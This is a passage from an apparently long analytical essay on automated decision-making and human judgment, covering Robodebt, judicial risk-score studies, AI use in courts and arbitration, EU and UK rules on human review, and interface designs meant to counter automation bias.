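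Before the scheme, compliance officers usually investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for payslips. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. By late 2016 the agency was sending about 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to find the payslips themselves. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

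In 2023, a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said no new law was needed. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times from March 2017 that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings, but it kept averaging income.

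The scheme took judgment away from compliance officers and moved the important decisions to the senior officials and ministers who designed and defended it. The policy did most of the harm. A clerk who averaged the woman's income by hand would have produced the same false debt, and officials had sometimes used averages before 2015. Automation let the agency repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times and removed the officers who might have looked at a payslip and seen that the average was wrong.

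Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough for a schoolchild to check, so the common complaint that people can't understand algorithms doesn't apply. But recipients experienced the scheme as what Arendt called bureaucracy, rule by nobody. People had in fact made the decisions, and the Commission referred a number of individuals for further investigation, but it took an inquiry with the power to compel witnesses to establish who had known what.

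### What judges do with risk scores

Judges who get a risk score usually keep the final decision, so researchers can see how often they depart from the score. Virginia began giving judges scores for nonviolent felony offenders in the early 2000s, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Offenders who scored below a cutoff got a recommendation for an alternative punishment. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just below the cutoff with otherwise very similar offenders just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

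Judges did pay attention to the scores, but fewer than half of the people whom the system recommended for an alternative punishment got one. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, because incarceration time shifted from people with low scores to people with high ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over the years.

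The judges tended to depart from the recommendations in favor of young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so they get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After judges began receiving the scores, young defendants became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been about 15 points. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

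The judges may have predicted reoffending well enough but thought that a 19-year-old deserved another chance. A researcher who cares only about reoffending would count that leniency as a mistake in prediction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that studies comparing bail judges with an algorithm may therefore exaggerate how badly judges predict.

Virginia's judges kept their discretion and used it both to spare young people and to treat Black defendants worse. In the courts where the scores had most influence, the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences grew, partly because judges more readily excused a high score when the defendant was white. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites the Virginia research as a warning that removing bias from a score does not necessarily remove it from how the score is used.

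Virginia also scored sex offenders, but the only change its policy allowed for them was longer sentences for those with high scores. Sentences still fell overall. Drawing on their interviews, Stevenson and Doleac suggest this may be because a low score gives judges some protection. Judges may face public anger if they release someone who then commits a crime, but they rarely do for locking up a harmless person.

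Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence for this kind of protection in Kentucky. Bail judges there could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation against money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction.

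Lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 50 percent relative to those for high-risk defendants. Some of this increase came from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels and now had to consider them. After accounting for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cutoff. The recommendation also raised lenient decisions by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new about these people from the "low risk" label, but they could now share the blame if something went wrong.

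It is hard to say whether these judges surrendered their judgment. A judge who follows the advice because doing so is safe has stopped thinking about the defendant, but another may have wanted to release such defendants all along and lacked the nerve. In both cases, whoever decided that "moderate" risk was low enough for release made an important choice that had belonged to the judge.

Kentucky also shows that relying on old data does not always preserve old practices, since the state used a score built on past cases to change its judges' habits. However, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release.

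### Two randomized trials

The strongest evidence on how judges respond to scores comes from trials of the Public Safety Assessment, which predicts missed court dates and new crimes from a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. In each trial, researchers randomly chose whether the judge saw the assessment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, and *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah.

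The table gives percentages of all cases in each group. "Release" means release without cash bail.

| Judge's decision and score's advice | Wisconsin, score hidden | Wisconsin, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose release | 54.1 | 57.3 | 13.3 | 18.0 |
| Both were stricter | 15.8 | 18.2 | 29.0 | 30.3 |
| Only the judge was stricter | 9.4 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 46.1 |
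| Only the score was stricter | 20.7 | 17.1 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Total disagreement | 30.1 | 24.5 | 57.7 | 51.7 |

Judges disagreed with the score about 6 percentage points less often in both places when they could see it, a drop of roughly a fifth in Wisconsin and a tenth in Utah. Judges in Utah still often overruled the score, requiring bail or jail for about 72 percent of the people whose score indicated release, compared with 80 percent when they couldn't see it.

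Although both places used the same assessment, the judge in Wisconsin was usually more lenient than the score, while the judges in Utah were usually much harsher. Judges may differ between the two states, but the advice they receive also differs, because each jurisdiction has its own formula for turning the scores into a recommendation. The people who write that formula decide how much risk the public should accept, which makes them designers with discretion in Bovens and Zouridis's sense.

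In Wisconsin, seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that decisions based on the score alone would have been worse than the judge's, mainly because they would have required bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. A language model they tested in the judge's place also did worse. An earlier analysis of preliminary data from the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky.

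These results seem to contradict research in another American city, where most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, one reason was that the weaker judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though an address did little to predict risk. But the algorithms and the courts were different. Whether an agency should want its officials to defer to a score depends on the score and the officials, and it has to test both.

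The Utah trial also complicates the idea that a human judge gives people individual attention. The judge decided without a hearing, after reading the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal record turned up, and never heard from the defendant or a lawyer. The state's procedure, not the score, kept defendants with a good explanation from giving it.

Imai and colleagues also criticize risk scores in general. A score predicts what will happen if the judge releases a defendant without bail, but the judge needs to know whether setting bail would change that outcome. Some defendants will stay out of trouble with or without bail, and others will be rearrested either way. Bail may prevent some defendants from committing a crime but lead others to commit one, for instance because they lose their jobs. A high score doesn't show whether bail would make a particular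 defendant less or more likely to commit a crime.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most and that judges don't seem to rely on them too much. That is a fair reading of the evidence and should calm some fears that judges will surrender their judgment to automated systems. But a judge who gets a risk score still has to reach a decision and write the reasons, whereas a language model can supply both.

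### Language models in court and arbitration

In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge had used AI to write a decision that cited cases that didn't exist. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes how Quebec's courts responded. Their joint guidelines let judges use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, and to find information in a specified set of sources. Judges may not use it to assess evidence or credibility, reason about the law, decide the outcome or draft the reasons.

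The Quebec judge gave up at least the task of checking the legal authorities, and the software contributed directly to the harm by inventing them. The line set by the guidelines is reasonable but will be hard to enforce. A tool that rephrases a judge's reasons can change them slightly, and a tool that searches a long file influences which facts the judge sees.

Parties may have little recourse against a judge who relies wholly on AI. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026) reports a ruling that judicial immunity covered a judge accused of doing so. This immunity, which long predates AI, protects judges from lawsuits over their official acts, even bad ones, and the usual remedy is an appeal. But an appeal court mostly considers whether the order was wrong. If it was right, the losing party may have no remedy for the judge's failure to think about the case.

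Lawyers can also hand over their judgment to AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (2026) describes a November hearing in Illinois at which a lawyer answered nearly all of Judge Nancy Rosenstengel's questions by reading a chatbot's replies from his phone. She saw no sign that he stopped to assess them, and has since banned the use of AI to present arguments in her court. A judge asks such questions partly to find out where a case is weak. If the lawyer only reads out a chatbot's replies, the judge doesn't learn what he would concede, and his client loses an advocate who knows the case.

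Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, report that the Shenzhen Intermediate Court uses language models at 85 points in its handling of almost all civil and commercial cases, and that this has made the court more efficient. The number of points doesn't show whether judges have handed over any of their judgment, because a model that sorts documents at 84 points and drafts the ruling at one would matter mainly for the draft.

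AI can take a larger role in arbitration, where the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it, because they can also consent to the use of AI. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. The system evaluates the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews it before issuing it. Software now does much of the judging, as in Nevada's unemployment appeals, but here both parties have agreed to its use.

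Consent answers much of the argument from individual justice, since two building firms may reasonably prefer a quick, cheap decision to a human hearing. It would be a much weaker answer if companies put such a clause into contracts that employees or customers have to accept. Consent also doesn't show whether the human arbitrator is still judging. To find out, the association could give some of the same disputes to arbitrators who haven't seen the draft and check how often they reach a different award.

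## Human review and other ways to keep people judging

The American Arbitration Association chose to have a person review its AI's draft awards. In Europe, the law often requires organizations to involve a person when they automate important decisions about people. Lawmakers assumed that this person would notice when the system was wrong and act, but there is a good deal of evidence that people often don't. Researchers have therefore tried to help reviewers by changing the software, the order of the work and the conditions people work in.

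### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

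If the welfare office were in the EU, it could use the thirty-day rule to penalize claimants without human involvement only if a law authorized this. EU law also makes exceptions for contracts and consent, but a benefit isn't a contract, and a claimant can hardly consent freely to a penalty.

In guidance from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The office therefore could not get around the word "solely" by having a caseworker click "approve" on each penalty.

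The EU Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023, when it ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had turned down a loan applicant with a poor score from the German credit bureau SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the lender's step had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to say.

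The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to be drawing strongly on it, and a loan officer who studied every file might still agree with an accurate score 95 percent of the time. This hardly matters to the applicant, since anyone denied a loan because of a score needs to be able to challenge the score, however carefully the loan officer thought about it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that it would state when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The digital rights network EDRi warned in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that automation could become the default for decisions about jobs and credit, and that human intervention could become a formality. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise among member states dropped the plan to weaken the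 article.

However, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), a later draft dated June, kept part of the plan. An explanatory passage would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A lender could then automate refusals much more easily, and applicants would have to rely on asking for a review afterward.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed on their position on October 21. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Members of Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package's privacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking*. So the original Article 22 still applies as of December 2026.

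### Oversight by design

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many that agencies, lenders and employers use to decide on benefits, loans and jobs, and some that help judges interpret the law. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

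None of these duties is binding yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amending law postponing them took effect on July 27. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as one for deciding benefit claims, from December 2, 2027. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will apply to systems built into products from August 2, 2028, and the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to spell out how developers can comply. Organizations must already support their staff's AI literacy.

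Article 14 improves on Article 22 by making developers partly responsible for whether oversight can work. But knowing about automation bias does little to prevent it. Even doctors trained in AI literacy have followed a language model's wrong advice.

### The United Kingdom's version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, which have been in force since February 2026. Under these rules a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Approving a system's output without considering it therefore doesn't meet the test in the UK statute itself, while in the EU that interpretation comes from guidance.

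The same Act makes it easier to make decisions without a human. British organizations may now automate most significant decisions as long as they tell the people affected, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, so they would often apply to decisions about disability benefits.

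The UK thus defines human involvement more clearly than the EU does, but requires it less often. For many decisions, a person will judge the case only if somebody complains. The claimant in the late-report case reads little English and relies on her brother for her letters, so she might never find out that she could ask for a person to review her case.

### Green's criticism

Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. (This is not the Green who wrote about moral deskilling.) Twenty of them restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasized the official's discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green's argument runs roughly like this:

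1. Governments let agencies use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. This protects people only if the overseer can tell good outputs from bad ones.
3. Most research suggests that people are poor at this. They accept wrong outputs and override right ones.
4. So oversight offers little protection, but it makes the algorithm look safe enough to use.
5. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer, who had the last word.

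Green supports the third premise with a study of London police officers using live facial recognition, who judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. For the fourth, Green points to the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin, which both accepted risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges have discretion over how to use them. The developer of the COMPAS score admitted that the score is sometimes wrong and wrote that staff should be encouraged to override it, which makes any mistake that gets through look like the staff's fault.

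Even a fairly careful reviewer can do more harm than good. Suppose a system produces 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are wrong, and a caseworker corrects 40 percent of the wrong ones but wrongly changes 5 percent of the right ones. He fixes 40 decisions and spoils 45. If only 20 drafts are wrong, the same caseworker fixes 8 and spoils 49. As systems become more accurate, reviewers have to become more discerning to avoid making the results worse.

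The evidence for the third premise is mixed. Green also cites a study of a child welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the score's errors. In the later bail trial in Wisconsin, the judge did better than the score would have alone. So it is too strong to say that people can't oversee algorithms. The weaker claim, that nobody should assume without testing that they can, is well supported and is enough for most of Green's argument.

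A defender of human review might also say that it has purposes besides catching errors. A claimant who explains her brother's illness to an official and gets an answer has received something of value, even if the outcome stays the same. This is a good argument for hearings, but not for having an official sign a draft she never sees. Engin and colleagues, who want humans to remain answerable for some public decisions, likewise reject the assumption that a formal human presence is enough for accountability.

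Green would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Green doesn't want to abolish human review and let algorithms decide alone, which would risk another Robodebt.

This puts responsibility on the institution that chose the system. It would also make the welfare agency explain why it wants to score people for lateness, which no reviewer of individual files gets to ask. But agencies can treat a written justification as a formality too, and the evidence used for approval may be out of date once the vendor updates the model or the caseload doubles.

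### What a meaningful review would take

The caseworker needs enough time to review each file. With forty files in an eight-hour day, he has 12 minutes for each, and a telephone call through an interpreter could take all 12. An agency that can't pay for a proper review of every file could have him properly review only some, perhaps the disputed ones and a random sample, and admit that the software decides the rest.

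The reviewer also needs information that the system didn't have. If he sees only the draft, he can check whether it is coherent but not whether it is true. He should have the original file, a way to reach the claimant, and a plain statement of what any score predicts.

Reviewers usually have the formal authority to depart from the system's output, but they may also need a way to get the cause of an error fixed. A caseworker who can choose only between "good cause" and "no good cause" can cancel one claimant's penalty but can't get the office to start recording what people report at the counter, so the next claimant will have the same problem.

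The last condition, that departing should carry no penalty, is easy to violate by accident. If an office asks for written reasons only when a caseworker disagrees with the system, agreeing becomes the faster way to finish a case. The office could ask for a sentence of reasons either way. It should also treat a caseworker who followed a wrong draft no better than one who wrongly departed from a right one. Judges seem to find it easier to be lenient when they can put part of the blame on a score, and caseworkers probably worry about blame in a similar way.

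Green doubts that even this would be enough, since American judges already have the authority to override risk scores and often use it badly. An agency can test whether its review works by mixing some drafts it knows to be wrong into the caseworker's pile, and stopping those cases before they affect anyone. It should count both how many wrong drafts he catches and how many correct ones he makes wrong, because a caseworker who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

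### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

One way to stop people from simply adopting an answer is to delay showing it to them. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to give their own answer first, some had to click to see the advice, and some had to wait for it.

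Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than if they saw the advice and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so staff who could choose their own software would probably not choose them. People who already enjoy effortful thinking also benefited most.

Later research suggests that answering first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

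So this design reliably gives people an occasion to judge, but it may not make them more discerning. Whether it makes decisions more accurate depends on how good the AI is. If the system is very accurate, a caseworker who keeps his first impression when the system disagrees will usually be wrong.

### Questions instead of verdicts

A system can also ask a question instead of giving a verdict. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Valdemar Danry and colleagues had 204 people judge whether short arguments were logically sound. They were better at spotting flawed arguments when the AI asked a question that pointed toward the flaw than when it explained the flaw or when they had no help. The AI was always correct, so the result doesn't show what happens when a question is misleading.

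Asking the caseworker "Who filled in the earlier form?" may be more useful than giving him a draft that says the claimant knew the rules, because he has to find out the answer, whereas he could sign the draft without checking it. A system could also argue against whatever he proposes. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024) tried this with groups by having a language model play devil's advocate against another AI's recommendation, and found that it showed some promise in helping groups rely on the recommendation more appropriately. But whoever designs such a system influences the decision through the questions it raises, and the caseworker may not consider the brother if the system never asks about relatives.

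Few of these experiments measure whether people get better at deciding unaided. Buçinca and colleagues measured this in a 2025 experiment with 628 people. Some got an ordinary explanation of the AI's answer, while others got one that compared that answer with the one a person would probably have given. The comparison improved people's own decision-making skills more than the ordinary explanation did, without making their decisions less accurate. However, a short experiment can't show whether the benefit would last through years of casework.

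People also differ in how inclined they are to check what an AI tells them. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) presents a 13-item questionnaire that measures this inclination, developed in six studies with 1,341 participants. In the last study, people with higher scores used more ways of verifying an AI's answers and were better at judging whether a chatbot's claims were true. If an agency used the questionnaire to hire reviewers, applicants would soon learn which answers to give. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching people to check would make them as accurate as those who do it by habit.

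### Interfaces for judges

In 2024 the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. When dictionaries didn't settle the question, he asked chatbots and described the experiment in a separate opinion. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* (Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman) objects less to the language models than to the chat window, which shows one answer but not how much it might change if the judge asked again. Seeing an answer can also bias a judge toward it.

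They propose interfaces that show many answers side by side, highlight where the answers overlap, and keep a record that others can check. For long documents, they suggest highlighting the important passages while keeping the full text on the screen. A caseworker who skims a highlighted file could still come across the brother's hospital stay, which a summary might have left out.

Nielsen and colleagues base their argument on Newsom's opinions and existing tools, not on a trial in which judges used the new interfaces. Showing a model's answers side by side would reveal that it is unstable, but not that it is consistently wrong. When GPT-4.1 decided the car accident case under Wyoming's rule, it applied the wrong state's law every time, so its answers would have looked reassuring side by side.

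According to research on a court in Shenzhen, judges there decided the outcome first and then had a language model write the justification. This resembles designs in which people answer first, except that the model always argues for what the judge has already decided. The judge can therefore easily overlook its mistakes, and loses the chance to discover while writing that the reasons don't hold up. It would be better to have the model argue the other side.

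Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will turn to AI mostly in hard cases, where they are least sure of themselves and the AI may be most likely to fail. If so, rules that allow AI for routine work and rely on judges to be careful with the rest are based on a mistaken assumption about where the danger is.

### Students who took their judgment back

Most of these designs assume that people could judge the output if something made them stop and think. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) studied people who often couldn't. It followed 43 senior software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada, who built a web application in teams and were encouraged to use AI. Twenty of them had never done web development.

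Many students described accepting code they could not evaluate and then getting stuck in a program they didn't understand. One said of their team, "None of us felt like we knew more than the AI did". When the code failed, some asked a different AI model instead of working out what was wrong. Students also described feeling ashamed and said the work felt empty and not their own, which gave them little reason to start trying again.

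After students complained about the pace, the teachers gave them extra time for the first deadline and reduced the requirements for the second. Halfway through the course, the teachers added a lecture and a lab on working with AI. Students learned to use it first to understand the problem, then to draft a plan for the team to review, and only then to write code, in small steps they could check.

Some students said these changes helped them take back control. One used the lighter workload to research things instead of asking the AI to do them. A team whose project had failed badly at the first deadline spent three hours together watching tutorials on their software framework, and could then see that the AI was not handling it properly. Another student still relied heavily on AI because of time pressure, but regained control and got better results by keeping each chat to one small problem.

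The study can't show how much the deadlines or the teaching contributed. Both changed in the same course, the students were gaining experience anyway, and there was no comparison class. The study also relies on students' accounts of themselves, and nobody tested whether they could build such a program alone.

Still, the legal conditions for meaningful review are vague about what a reviewer needs to know. Extra time helped the team with the tutorials because the students used it to learn enough to recognize bad code. A new caseworker with an hour per file and full authority to depart from the draft may sign it anyway if he has never learned to recognize good cause.

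The study's multiple-choice surveys barely detected the problem. Almost all the students reported that AI saved time or helped them reach their goals, and the accounts of surrender emerged in group discussions and written comments. A welfare agency that asks its staff to rate new software from 1 to 5 could easily miss the same problem.

### What each remedy protects

The last three columns of the table correspond to displacement, surrender and erosion.

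| Remedy | Occasions to judge | Scrutiny | Unaided ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on solely automated decisions | Yes, unless an exception applies | Not guaranteed | Not addressed |
| Human review on request | Only when someone asks | More likely, since someone has objected | Little practice |
| Time, information, authority and no penalty | Makes existing ones real | Makes it possible | Practice in checking, less in starting from a raw file |
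| Own answer first | Yes, in every case | Less agreement with both right and wrong advice | Plausible, but untested over years |
| Questions or counter-arguments | Yes, if the system gives no verdict | Better in short experiments | Not yet tested over years |
| Many answers side by side | No new ones | Untested with judges | Unknown |
| Slower deadlines and teaching | More, by students' accounts | More, by students' accounts | Probably some, but not measured |

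The law does most to give people occasions to judge and least to preserve their ability to do so. Article 14 and its companion rule require overseers to be competent, but don't require them ever to work without the system. An agency could comply by hiring experienced caseworkers now and still have nobody able to replace them in twenty years.

The most direct remedy would be for caseworkers to decide some files without a draft. If the office picked one file in ten at random, each caseworker would decide four this way each day. New staff would learn from ordinary cases, and the office could compare these decisions with the system's to see whether either was getting worse.

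The claimants in those files might get a slower or less accurate decision for the sake of a caseworker's training. To limit this, the office could run the system afterward and send any file where the two disagree to a second caseworker, who would see both answers without knowing which came from the system.
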